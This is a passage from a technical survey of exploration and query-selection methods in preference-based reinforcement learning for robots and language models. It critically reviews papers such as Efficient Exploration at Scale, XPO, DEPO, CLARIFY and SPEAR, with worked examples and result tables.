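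This supports using exploration and selection together, but it is limited evidence about stages because the task, running, has no clear stages and the exploration took place only before the first query. The versions without practice also had no other early exploration, so the experiment doesn't show whether practising distinct skills is better than *PEBBLE*'s simpler search for unfamiliar states.

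SENIOR (Ni et al.) and UBP2 (Nabail et al.) also combine exploration with query selection. UBP2 ranks pairs from the whole replay buffer, whereas most methods rank only a random batch. Neither SENIOR nor UBP2 checks whether the two segments in a pair belong to the same stage.

Temporal distance could also serve both purposes. *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* (2025) uses it as an exploration bonus, equal to the smallest temporal distance from any earlier state in the episode to the current one. Waving the gripper back and forth earns a small bonus, because each position is easy to reach from the last few. A state the policy rarely reaches, such as one with the drawer half open, earns a larger one, even if the gripper has moved only a few centimetres.

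STAIR already trains a network that estimates this distance, so adding the bonus should take little extra computation. Researchers could test STAIR's selection rule and ordinary disagreement selection on arm tasks, each with and without the bonus. Running all four combinations at several query budgets would show how much feedback each part saves and whether stage-aware selection benefits from a more varied buffer.

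## Exploration when the learner is a language model

When the learner is a language model, each preference query shows the labeller a prompt and two responses. The model is the policy, and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word) to the text. The model avoids some of the difficulties a robot faces, because it has no transitions to learn (adding a token always has the same result) and can write another response in seconds without wear or risk. It has also been trained on a huge amount of text before the first query, so its early responses are coherent enough to compare.

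For a language model, exploring means generating and choosing responses worth comparing. If a model almost always gives the standard explanation of a theorem and has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a much clearer one, the labeller will probably never see the clearer one.

Researchers have tried two remedies. The first is to generate many responses to each prompt and show the labeller the most informative pair. Like query selection from a replay buffer, this method can choose only among responses the model already produces, although the labeller's choices then change what the model writes next. The second is to add an optimism term to the training objective to encourage the model to write responses it would otherwise rarely produce.

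### Choosing two responses from a hundred

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, had Gemini Nano, a small Google model, write 100 responses to each prompt. They then compared four ways of picking two of them:

- Passive exploration takes two responses at random.
- Boltzmann exploration favours responses with a high predicted reward and ignores uncertainty.
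- Infomax is disagreement-based selection with an ensemble of ten reward models.
- Double Thompson sampling draws one reward model at random and takes its favourite response, then draws again until it gets a different favourite.

Here is an invented example with three reward models and four responses:

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 |
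| C | −3 | 0 | −1 |
| D | 0 | −3 | −1 |

Infomax picks C and D because the variance of the predicted outcome is 0.137 for that pair and 0.047 for A and B. But every model rates C and D below A and B, so comparing them would not help the agent find the best response. Double Thompson sampling compares A with B because each is rated highest by at least one model. IDRL follows the same principle by querying only differences between candidate policies.

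In the experiments, infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many queries to match passive exploration's performance at 30,000 queries. Boltzmann exploration was the best of the rules that don't use uncertainty estimates, but it also did much worse than double Thompson sampling.

These experiments improved only the reward model. Gemini Nano's weights never changed, and the finished system wrote 100 responses and returned the one with the highest predicted reward. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, also from 2024, describes two obstacles to training the language model in the same way: sampling from the full distribution of plausible reward functions is intractable for nearly all large reward models, and such a distribution does not easily turn into a model that writes text.

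### Updating both models after every batch

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained the language model as well. They used Gemma, an open-weight Google model, in a version with 9 billion parameters, and 200,000 training prompts on topics such as writing, coding and science. They compared four methods:

| Method | Source of the responses | Pair shown to the labeller |
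|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Random |
| Periodic | A model retrained from scratch every 25,600 labels | Random |
| Online | The current model, updated after every 64 labels | Random pair from 16 responses |
| Information-directed exploration | The current model, updated after every 64 labels | Most uncertain pair from 16 responses |

Information-directed exploration, the full method, works as follows.

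1. The language model writes sixteen responses to each of 64 prompts. At each step it picks from its five likeliest tokens, which adds some variety.
2. Sixteen responses form 120 possible pairs. An ensemble of 100 reward models predicts the outcome of each pair, and the program picks the pair with the greatest variance in those predictions.
3. The labeller chooses one response from each selected pair.
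4. The program updates the reward models with the 64 answers.
5. The language model trains on the updated reward model's predictions, and the cycle starts again with new prompts.

In one example, the prompt asks whether a comment about water-rich foods is positive or negative. Before any training, the variance rule would select the responses "positive" and "Neutral" rather than "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing.

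In step 5, the online method trains the language model on the labelled pairs and, for each labelled prompt, on the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. It then trains on pairs from another 64 unlabelled prompts, which the reward model has ranked. Each batch therefore uses 128 prompts but needs only 64 labels. Information-directed exploration trains the model in much the same way.

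### Keeping the ensemble diverse

The 100 reward models in the ensemble share one large network that processes the prompt and response, because running 100 complete models would take a great deal of compute. Each model adds small networks of its own, and these additions increase the number of parameters by well under 5%.

Each member combines a fixed network with random weights and a second network that learns from the answers. Suppose the fixed networks of two members give an unfamiliar response rewards of +1 and −1. Without relevant answers, training does not push the second networks to cancel this difference, so the two members disagree. After many answers about similar responses, the trained networks should cancel most of it. The fixed networks therefore make members less likely to agree by accident about text for which there is no evidence, a danger with the small ensembles in robot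 experiments.

The 2026 method chooses pairs by essentially the same infomax rule that did worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024. Asghari and colleagues do not include double Thompson sampling among their four methods, so it is unclear which rule would do better here. Infomax may waste fewer queries than it did in 2024, when the candidates always came from the same unimproved model. If the language model keeps improving, its sixteen current responses should include fewer that the labeller would clearly reject.

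### The affirmative nudge

Earlier online methods often improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with a small positive number, ε, which they call an affirmative nudge. When the language model trains on response A from a pair, the signal for A is

signal = P(A preferred to B) − 0.5 + ε

A positive signal makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If the reward model gives A an 80% chance of winning, the signals without the nudge are 0.3 for A and −0.3 for B. With an illustrative ε of 0.02, they become 0.32 and −0.28.

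The nudge may help because the signals for a pair otherwise cancel exactly. Making B less likely frees probability, some of which can go to responses that neither the labeller nor the reward model has judged. The nudge gives the model a small overall push towards text it actually writes. A separate penalty limits how far each update can move the model from a running average of its recent versions.

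Asghari and colleagues also tried lowering the learning rate and going back to a version from before the collapse. Both gave worse results than the nudge.

### Separating online updating from exploration

Information-directed exploration with fewer than 20,000 labels matched offline training with 200,000. The reduction in labels is more than tenfold, but it comes from several changes made at once.

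The offline method collects all its labels on responses from the starting model. As training moves the model away from those responses, the reward model has to score text unlike anything the labeller compared, a problem similar to the query-policy misalignment described by Hu and colleagues. The online method avoids this by collecting labels on current responses, but it still shows the labeller random pairs. Its advantage over the offline method therefore measures the combined benefit of frequent updates and the nudge that stabilises them. The further advantage of information-directed exploration measures the benefit of choosing uncertain pairs.

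Asghari and colleagues found large gains from both. However, they report the tenfold saving only for the full method compared with offline training, so the saving from exploration alone must be smaller. The periodic method is also a stronger baseline than the offline one, because it already collects new labels on improved responses.

The labels came from a simulator that was trained on real human feedback and built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model than Gemma. The same simulator judged the final responses, so the tenfold saving measures how quickly Gemma learned the simulator's preferences.

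### The thousandfold projection

The paper's larger figure, a 1,000-fold saving, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted each method's win rate against the starting model, after n labels, to the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n / a)^(−b)

where a and b are constants estimated separately for each method. Extending the curves, they project that information-directed exploration with one million labels would match offline training with one billion. But there were only 200,000 training prompts, with one label for each. A million labels is five times that number and a billion is 5,000 times.

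The projected saving is sensitive to b. It grows from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at one million only if b is about 2.2 times as large for exploration as for offline training. If the ratio were 1.8, the projected saving would be about 230-fold. The formula also assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100%. In the 2024 experiments, every method's curve seemed to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to the reward model's limited capacity.

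### Pairs with a large gap in quality

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested ways to select response pairs for a dataset that others can use to train models. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models from 12 families each write a response. An ensemble estimates the quality of all 30 responses, a selection rule picks two, and another language model judges which is better. Because the candidates come from many models, they can include good responses that the model in training would rarely write itself.

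Two new rules are designed to select pairs of responses with a large gap in quality. The first draws two reward models at random and pairs the response that one model rates highest with the response that the other rates lowest. In the earlier example, it would pair A or B with C or D. The second rule, DeltaUCB, picks the pair in which one response has the highest plausible chance of beating the other.

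Both rules did better than infomax and double Thompson sampling in tests of the reward model and of the language model trained on the data. Their datasets matched or beat those built without active selection, with as little as one-sixth of the annotations. Part of that reduction comes from needing only two judgements per prompt, compared with four in the original UltraFeedback method.

DeltaUCB closely resembles UBP2's selection rule, which also favours pairs with a likely winner. Melikidze and colleagues based their rules on the idea that a clear difference between two responses gives a good training signal even when neither response is excellent. Their results suggest that UBP2's success was not specific to robot arms.

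### A negative result for active selection

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found little or no benefit from choosing response pairs actively. The trained models had 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and AI judges labelled the pairs. The active method first picks prompts for which the model's responses are hardest to predict. It then picks the pairs with the largest difference in reward, as implied by the model's own probabilities.

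The table shows some of their results on training models to avoid harmful responses. The win rate is against the starting model. The last two columns show the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, in percentage points. Each figure is the average of three runs.

| Judge and model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
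| GPT-5-mini, Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5-mini, Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| DeBERTa, Gemma-2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |

With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random pairs gave higher win rates on all three models, while active selection gave slightly better benchmark scores. Active selection helped most when training was prone to collapse. With DeBERTa, a weak reward model, some runs using random selection collapsed, which explains the large average loss of accuracy.

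The win rate can stay high despite such a collapse. When Gemma-2B trained with another reward model as the judge, its responses shrank from an average of 206 characters until all 16 sampled responses were empty by step 500. The win rate at that point was above 70%.

Active selection increased the time per cycle from 9 seconds to 181. The delay matters less when the labels come from a scarce specialist than when they come from a cheap AI judge. Asghari and colleagues' ensemble adds few parameters, so selection need not always be this slow.

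The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Oh and colleagues measure how varied the language model's responses are, not epistemic uncertainty about which response is better. A prompt asking for a poem can produce a hundred different poems even if the reward model predicts the labeller's preferences perfectly. They also compared methods at a fixed budget, so their experiments do not show how many labels each method needs to reach the same performance. Their results are still good evidence that selecting pairs by a plausible measure of informativeness does not reliably beat random choice.

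### Why random sampling can miss good responses

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Researchers have added optimism to DPO to reach responses that rarely appear among the samples.

DPO starts from the usual goal of earning a high reward while staying close to a reference model, normally the model before preference training. A number β sets the penalty for moving away. If r(y) is the reward of response y, the best policy π satisfies

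π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp[r(y) / β] / Z

where π_ref is the reference model and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β · log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] + β · log Z

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison. A language model's probabilities therefore define a reward model, and DPO adjusts them to fit the labeller's answers using the Bradley-Terry formula.

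Online DPO repeatedly asks for labels on two responses drawn from the current model. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, proved that this can fail even when only two responses are possible. If the reference model gives the better one a tiny probability, online DPO may still not have found a good policy after

½ · exp[1 / (8β)]

rounds. With β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds. With β = 0.005, it is about 36 billion. A small β allows the model to move far from the reference, but the model has no reason to do so until it happens to sample the better response.

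### Turning optimism into one extra term

Xie and colleagues' method, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

loss = DPO loss + α · Σ log π(y′)

where the sum runs over responses y′ drawn from the reference model, and α sets the amount of optimism. Minimising this loss lowers the probability of responses the reference model typically writes, which leaves more probability for others.

To see why this is optimism, let V be the best achievable value for a prompt, counting both the reward and the penalty. It equals β · log Z, so

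V = r(y) − β · log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

for every response y. The true reward of a familiar response and its probability under the reference model are fixed. A model that gives the familiar response a lower probability is therefore acting as if V were higher, which means that something else must be better.

For example, suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The reference model writes the familiar one 90% of the time, its reward is 0, and β is 1. The best policy then depends on the reward of the unfamiliar response:

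| Reward of unfamiliar response | Best value V | Probability of familiar response | Probability of unfamiliar response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 55% | 45% |
| 4 | 1.85 | 14% | 86% |

If nobody has compared the two responses, all three rows are consistent with the data. XPO's extra term favours the lower rows, so the model generates the unfamiliar response more often. If the labeller then rejects it, the DPO loss lowers that response's probability.

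Xie and colleagues prove that XPO avoids the exponential dependence on 1/β. The number of comparisons it needs grows with a measure of how widely the possible policies differ in the responses they produce. That number still grows exponentially with the range of rewards, for the same reason that κ does in the robot bounds. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) introduced another method, POPO, to remove the exponential dependence on the reward range.

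XPO had a modest advantage over DPO in its first experiments. After three rounds of training on Llama-3-8B, XPO scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat responses, and DPO scored 27.3. On a harder chat test, XPO scored 27.2 and DPO scored 24.9. Xie and colleagues warn that repeating a run can change these scores by 3 to 4 points, so chance could explain both differences.

### A bonus that has no effect

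A common theoretical form of the optimism bonus directly favors reward models that predict a high V. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, proved that under DPO's usual penalty this form leads to the same policies as no bonus. The optimization can raise V by adding the same amount to every response's reward, which changes neither the comparisons nor the best policy.

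XPO's practical term changes the probabilities of particular responses, so it does not have this flaw. In Li and colleagues' experiments, however, XPO had a higher win rate than DPO on Mistral (79.7% to 78.4%) but a lower one on Llama-3-8B (72.4% to 73.1%).

### DEPO's bonus from past comparisons

XPO's term also does not depend on how often the labeller has compared similar responses. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that earlier bonuses rely on averages over the current policy's responses, which are hard to estimate from limited past comparisons. If a few early comparisons wrongly make a type of response look bad, the model may soon stop writing it, and the labeller gets no chance to correct the mistake.

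Their method, DEPO, measures how well past comparisons cover each new one:

1. A frozen copy of the language model turns each response into a list of 512 numbers, which serve as its features.
2. The program subtracts one response's features from the other's to get a difference x.
3. A matrix Σ records the differences in all earlier comparisons, as in REGIME.
4. The uncertainty of the new comparison is √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x).

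This is the square root of REGIME's score. If the labeller has already compared many responses that differ in tone but few that differ in detail, a new pair that differs in detail is more uncertain and should get a larger bonus.

In its theoretical form, DEPO adds a weighted uncertainty term to the reward difference between a new response and one from an earlier version of the model. It then favours policies whose responses would probably win with this optimistic bonus.

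### DEPO's regret bound

Zhang and colleagues bound DEPO's regret, here the shortfall in its chance of winning comparisons, added up over T rounds. Each round uses one label. Without further assumptions, the part of the bound due to exploration is of the order of

d · √T

where d is the number of features. It also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the reward function's weights. The √T rate matches GINOP's.

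If the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space to at least a degree γ, the paper gives a second bound on the same part:

√d · (√(T/γ) + 1/γ²)

Under the paper's own assumptions, this bound cannot be tighter than d · √T, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, although the paper presents it as potentially tighter. The proof limits the length of each feature difference to 1. With the differences spread over d directions, γ is at most 1/d, and at that maximum √d · √(T/γ) equals d · √T. With 512 features, both expressions give 512√T, and the 1/γ² term only makes the paper's bound larger. The theory therefore supports DEPO's ordinary √T rate but does not show that good coverage makes learning faster.

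### What DEPO adds in practice

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B for three rounds with DPO, XPO, POPO and DEPO, using a reward model as the labeller. The table shows scores after the last round. The two win rates come from the same judge used in training, while the AlpacaEval 2 scores come from a different one.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Win rate, prompts like those in training | Win rate, general prompts |
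|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.1 ± 0.6 | 72.5% ± 0.7 | 91.2% ± 0.5 |
| XPO | 38.2 ± 0.7 | 72.9% ± 0.6 | 91.6% ± 0.4 |
| POPO | 40.1 ± 0.7 | 73.2% ± 0.5 | 92.4% ± 0.7 |
| DEPO | 41.6 ± 0.6 | 74.1% ± 0.5 | 92.8% ± 0.4 |

DEPO came first on all three measures. Its comparisons also covered the feature space more evenly than those of the other methods.

After two rounds, DEPO's win rates were 68.9% and 89.5%, still below DPO's after three. If the rounds were equally large and progress within each was steady, a rough estimate is that DEPO would match DPO's final win rates with about 10 to 16% fewer labels. This is much less than a tenfold reduction, but the DPO baseline here already collects labels on current responses, unlike the offline baseline of Asghari and colleagues.

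It is also unclear how much of DEPO's advantage comes from its measure of uncertainty. To save computation, the experiments use a simplified bonus that depends only on past comparisons. Training cannot change the uncertainty of those comparisons, which affects only how strongly the bonus acts on each one. The uncertainty term is typically 0.02, which changes that strength by at most about 2% in the published formula. For a comparison with ten times the typical uncertainty, the change could reach about 22%.

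The formula also appears to have the opposite effect from the one intended, possibly because of a misprint. As printed, it raises the probability of responses from the earlier version of the model, while the theoretical bonus would lower it. Zhang and colleagues tried typical values of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.01 and found that 0.02 worked best, but they do not report a test with the uncertainty set to zero, which would show whether past comparisons are guiding exploration.

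### When good responses are rare

Optimism should help most when the model seldom writes a good response by chance. Li and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems, removing about 5,000 that the starting model could solve within two attempts and training on the remaining 12,000. They measured how often the trained models solved a new problem at least once in 16 attempts. Averaged over three benchmarks, DPO scored 56.9%, while three versions of their optimism bonus scored between 61.9% and 62.8%. On ordinary chat prompts, the same versions raised DPO's win rate by only about 1 to 3 percentage points.

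DEPO's results on programming problems fit this explanation less well. It scored 4.9 points higher than DPO on easy problems and 4.3 points higher on medium ones, but only 1.0 point higher on hard ones, where good programs should be rarest. An optimism term can make an unusual response more likely, but this does not help find a correct program if the model cannot write one at all. Repeating the mathematics experiment on the 5,000 easier problems would show whether the bonus helps because correct answers are rare or because it improves training in general.

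## Questions the labeller cannot answer

When a reward model cannot predict which of two segments the labeller will prefer, the two are often about equally good, and people find such pairs hard to judge too. The labeller may therefore skip or wrongly answer a query that was chosen as informative. In Mu and colleagues' tests of S-EPOA, the scripted teacher had to guess on most of the queries chosen by disagreement.

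*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a robot that has to learn how fast to reach for a plate. The preferred speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. A rule designed to halve this range would have the labeller compare 4.9 with 5.1. A correct answer would rule out half of the possible speeds, but the labeller can't see the difference between the two.

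### The labeller's own uncertainty

Expected information gain, the rule that Zhou and Biyik used, deals with this problem because it takes the entropy of the predicted answer and subtracts the labeller's own uncertainty, averaged over the possible reward functions. Suppose the reward falls by 1 for every metre per second away from the preferred speed, and answers follow the Bradley-Terry model:

| Question | Entropy of predicted answer | Labeller's average uncertainty | Information gain |
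|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 or 5.1 m/s | 1 bit | 0.993 bits | 0.007 bits |
| 2 or 8 m/s | 1 bit | 0.244 bits | 0.756 bits |

Entropy selection ignores the labeller's uncertainty, so it scores the two questions equally. Volume removal, the rule that Bıyık and colleagues wanted to replace, does the same. They prove that showing the labeller two identical runs gets the best possible score under volume removal.

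In a user study, 15 people answered questions about two simulated tasks, and 12 answered questions about a task on a real robot. Half the questions came from an information-gain rule and half from a second rule. People found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions.

Choosing questions by information gain avoids hard ones only if the method correctly predicts which ones are hard. It predicts difficulty from the difference in reward, but a firm grip and a loose one can look almost the same in camera images even though their rewards differ.

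### Simulated errors in B-Pref

Before 2021, most experiments used a scripted teacher that never made mistakes. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues added five imperfect teachers, each with one flaw:

| Teacher | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Stochastic | Chooses at random, with the odds given by the Bradley-Terry model |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Declines to answer if both segments earn very little |
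| Equal | Reports a tie if the two rewards are close |
| Myopic | Gives each step 10% less weight than the next one |

With 50-step segments, the myopic teacher puts about 65% of the weight on the last ten steps. The thresholds for skipping a pair or calling it a tie rise as the agent improves. If an average segment earns a reward of 25, the Equal teacher labels two segments a tie when their rewards differ by less than 2.5.

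*PEBBLE* and Preference PPO worked well with ties and skips but often performed poorly with the Mistake and Stochastic teachers. On the four-legged robot, agents learned better from teachers that reported ties or skipped queries than from one that always picked a winner.

This helps to explain why entropy and disagreement selection did well on that robot despite producing more ties. A tie still trains the reward model to bring two predictions closer together, whereas a skipped query adds nothing and a guess is wrong half the time. Uncertain pairs are therefore a better choice for a labeller who reports ties than for one who guesses.

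Later researchers, including Cheng and colleagues in *RIME*, reused several of these teachers. The Mistake teacher is equally likely to be wrong about an obvious pair and a close one, so no selection rule can avoid its errors. The same is true of the wrong answers in *SENIOR*'s noise test. The Stochastic teacher is more realistic because it errs more often on close pairs. It picks the better segment 62% of the time when the rewards differ by 0.5, and 99% of the time when they differ by 5.

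### Learning from skipped queries

*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the queries that the labeller skips to learn which pairs to avoid. It works with a fixed set of recordings, so it involves no exploration.

1. A neural network turns each segment into a point in an abstract space.
2. Training moves the two points of a pair apart if the labeller chose a winner, and together if the labeller skipped the query.
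3. Training also moves the winners of different queries towards one another, and does the same for the losers.
4. The program works out how often the labeller answered past queries at each distance between points. It then keeps more of the candidate pairs at distances where answers were common.
5. From the remaining pairs, it picks those on which the reward models disagree most.

Suppose candidate pairs fall equally often at three distances, where the labeller answered 40%, 60% and 80% of past queries. After step 4, about 5% of the remaining pairs come from the first distance, 25% from the second and 70% from the third.

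In the main experiments, a scripted teacher skipped a query if the two segments' rewards differed by less than half the average segment's reward. The table shows the share of queries the teacher answered. OPRL selects queries by disagreement, while MR is a standard reward model that appears to use random queries.

| Task | CLARIFY | OPRL | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dial Turn | 76% | 32% | 47% |
| Hammer | 63% | 13% | 50% |
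| Sweep Into | 69% | 26% | 37% |
| Walker-walk | 47% | 16% | 36% |

In the table, disagreement selection got the fewest answers on all four tasks. This is not obvious from theory, because reward models cannot disagree about two identical segments. The S-EPOA proof shows that disagreement favours evenly matched pairs, but it assumes that the errors on the two segments are independent, which is unrealistic when the segments are nearly the same.

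OPRL did better than MR on all nine tasks in the main comparison, even though it got few answers. Those answers seem to have been more useful, although the two methods may also differ in other ways. Choosing only the pairs most likely to get an answer reduced CLARIFY's success rate from 77.5% to 61.3% on Dial Turn and from 68.0% to 48.6% on Sweep Into, probably because the selected pairs were too similar to one another.

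On Dial Turn, CLARIFY with 100 queries matched a comparison method with 2,000, at about 59% success. On Sweep Into, CLARIFY needed 500 queries to outperform that method with 2,000. The published table labels the method MR, but its averages at 1,000 queries match OPRL's in the main results, so the label may be wrong.

Mu and colleagues also tested CLARIFY with people. Unlike STAIR's human study, which checked only whether segments came from the same stage, this one measured how well people answered. They labelled 100 queries per run on Walker-walk, with three runs for each method:

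| Per 100 queries | CLARIFY | OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 55 | 36 |
| Wrong answers | 8 | 18 |
| Skipped | 37 | 47 |
| Average return | 421 | 266 |

CLARIFY reduced wrong answers by about as much as it reduced skips, so counting only skipped queries would miss much of the harm from unclear questions.

### SPEAR's vision-language labeller

*SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human labeller with a vision-language model. The model compares two camera images and either picks the one that shows more progress on the task or abstains. The simulation experiments used InternVL3-78B, an open-weight model. A query took about 30 seconds, far longer than a person usually needs.

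When the model saw both images at once, its answers tended to depend on the order of the images, and it sometimes attributed details of one to the other. SPEAR therefore asks the model to analyse each image separately before comparing them, and to abstain if it is unsure.

Wu and colleagues tested this procedure on five vision-language models. They took pairs of images from recordings of successful behaviour and varied how many frames apart the images were:

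| Frames apart | Abstained | Correct when answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 75.9% | 61.5% |
| 6–10 | 70.5% | 84.9% |
| 11–20 | 67.4% | 97.1% |
| 21–30 | 48.3% | 99.2% |
| 31 or more | 28.3% | 99.7% |

Of 100 queries about images 1 to 5 frames apart, the models would answer 24 and get 9 of those wrong. They also seem too cautious on easier pairs. When the images were 11 to 20 frames apart, they abstained two-thirds of the time, although nearly all their answers were correct.

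In a successful recording, the later image normally shows more progress, so this test leaves out some difficult comparisons. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives an example in which one image shows a gripper that has moved the object close to its goal but lost hold of the handle, and the other shows a gripper that has a firm grip but has made less progress. Which image is better depends on whether grip or progress matters more. A single fixed camera may also hide the detail needed to decide.

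### Multiplying information by the chance of an answer

SPEAR trains a small neural network to predict whether the labeller will answer a query. The network compares the overall content of the two images and also matches smaller regions, which can reveal whether a gripper is open or closed. It keeps learning from the labeller's answers and abstentions as the agent's behaviour changes. The program scores each pair by

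score = predicted chance of an answer × expected information from the answer

Here are three invented examples:

| Pair of images | Chance of an answer | Information | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two almost identical grips | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.035 |
| Closed drawer and fully open drawer | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.019 |
| Gripper at the handle and drawer slightly open | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.175 |

Multiplying makes sense if an abstention gives the reward model no information. The program then picks a varied set from the high-scoring pairs, so that the labeller doesn't get 40 versions of the same question.

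The network's predictions are useful but far from perfect. Their average squared error on Drawer Open was about 0.15, while always predicting a 50% chance would give 0.25. Matching the smaller regions contributed little, since the error was 0.154 without it.

To test the selection rule, Wu and colleagues trained agents on Drawer Open with each part of the score separately. The table shows success rates halfway through the million training steps and at the end:

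| Selection rule | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.1% ± 1.8 | 14.0% ± 15.9 |
| Information only | 3.3% ± 4.2 | 21.0% ± 19.0 |
| Chance of an answer only | 21.9% ± 19.8 | 69.7% ± 24.3 |
| Both | 58.4% ± 23.8 | 80.7% ± 13.2 |

Predicting which pairs the labeller could answer made by far the larger difference. Also selecting for information mainly made learning faster, and its final 11-point advantage is smaller than the variation between runs. Wu and colleagues call the information-only rule "entropy-only", so it may not subtract the labeller's uncertainty. In that case, predicting which pairs the labeller can answer partly makes up for a weakness in the information measure.

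These experiments used a simulated labeller because querying a real vision-language model so many times would have been too expensive. The labeller abstained and made mistakes at rates based on the tests of the five models. Pairs were easier for it when they differed more in true reward, whereas how easy a pair is for a real model depends on what the images show. A network that learns which pairs this labeller answers therefore also learns which pairs differ a lot in true reward. This may make the answerability rule look better than it would be with a real model, which might readily answer questions about images that look very different but show equal progress.

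### The saving of 680 queries

Wu and colleagues compared query counts with a real vision-language model. They measured how many queries SPEAR and RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that selects pairs at random, needed to reach 30% success on Drawer Open:

| | RL-VLM-F | SPEAR |
|---|---|---|
| Total queries | 1,640 | 960 |
| Abstentions | 55.5% | 29.6% |
| Answers | 729 | 676 |
| Hours | 13.6 | 9.1 |

SPEAR used 41% fewer queries but only 7% fewer answers. Even if it had needed all 729 answers, its lower abstention rate would have cut the total to about 1,036 queries. Avoiding abstentions therefore accounts for about 604 of the 680 queries saved, or nearly 90%. SPEAR learned only slightly more from each answer, even though it also favoured informative pairs and its clearer pairs should have led to fewer mistakes.

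Each abstention adds 30 seconds of computing, so avoiding them is worthwhile, but the saving would be smaller with a labeller who rarely abstains. Both methods use 40 queries every 10,000 steps, so the totals correspond to 240,000 and 410,000 steps. This means the comparison measures sample efficiency as much as feedback efficiency. The target is also low, though RL-VLM-F could not have reached a much higher one, since it averaged 34% on this task at the end of training.

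### A rough reward and random episodes

SPEAR explores in two ways. Before training, a vision-language model writes a program that calculates a rough reward from measurable quantities such as the distance between the gripper and the handle. The agent trains on this reward while the labeller answers the first queries. When the agent's return stops improving, it switches to the reward learned from preferences.

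In the second method, relay exploration, a random policy sometimes controls the agent for a while. The chance of this is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of episodes, so it is a tenth as high at episode 100 as at episode 1. The random behaviour keeps the agent from settling too early on a narrow set of movements.

Wu and colleagues tested these two parts with the simulated labeller:

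| Exploration | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.7% ± 2.5 | 24.8% ± 16.2 |
| Random policy | 26.1% ± 21.6 | 73.6% ± 19.5 |
| Rough reward | 39.8% ± 17.8 | 67.0% ± 21.9 |
| Both | 92.7% ± 8.9 | 88.3% ± 11.7 |

Either part alone raised final success by more than 40 points. This is strong evidence that exploration matters when the labeller can abstain. The random policy achieves much of the gain without estimating uncertainty. Using both parts made learning much faster, presumably because the rough reward brings the gripper to the handle and random movements from there sometimes open the drawer.

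The experiment does not show whether exploration matters more than query selection. SPEAR's full selection rule scored 80.7% in the selection test, which matches neither the score with full exploration here nor the score without it. The two tests seem to have used different exploration settings, so their gains are hard to compare.

### Results in simulation and on a real arm

With the real vision-language model as labeller, SPEAR averaged 88.9% success on six Meta-World tasks. RL-VLM-F averaged 65.1%, and a method that trains only on a reward program written by an AI model averaged 63.4%. About 70% of SPEAR's lead over RL-VLM-F came from Drawer Open and Button Press. Training on the written reward alone did slightly better than SPEAR on Window Open (87.7% to 84.9%). On Soccer, where the arm has to push a ball, it reached only 8.9%, compared with 95.1% for SPEAR.

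*PEBBLE* averaged only 51.4% even though its scripted teacher made no errors. This result is weak evidence about the value of a vision-language labeller, because the schedule allowed only about 4,000 queries in a million steps, whereas the original *PEBBLE* experiments used at least 25,000 on Drawer Open.

Wu and colleagues also trained one arm of a Mobile ALOHA robot directly in the real world, with a smaller vision-language model as the labeller:

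| Task | Steps | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer opening | 18,200 | 720 |
| Window opening | 16,600 | 660 |
| Ball pushing | 12,600 | 500 |

The paper reports that the robot learned all three tasks but gives no success rates or comparison with other methods. The researchers also limited the arm to a safe area and added a small penalty for pushing against obstacles, so the reward did not come from preferences alone.

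The real runs still took a lot of human time. A person had to put the object back after every 50 steps, or about 364 times for the drawer. The movements and fixed pauses alone took more than five hours. At three to five seconds per answer, a person could have answered all 720 queries in 36 to 60 minutes.

### Other ways to handle hard questions

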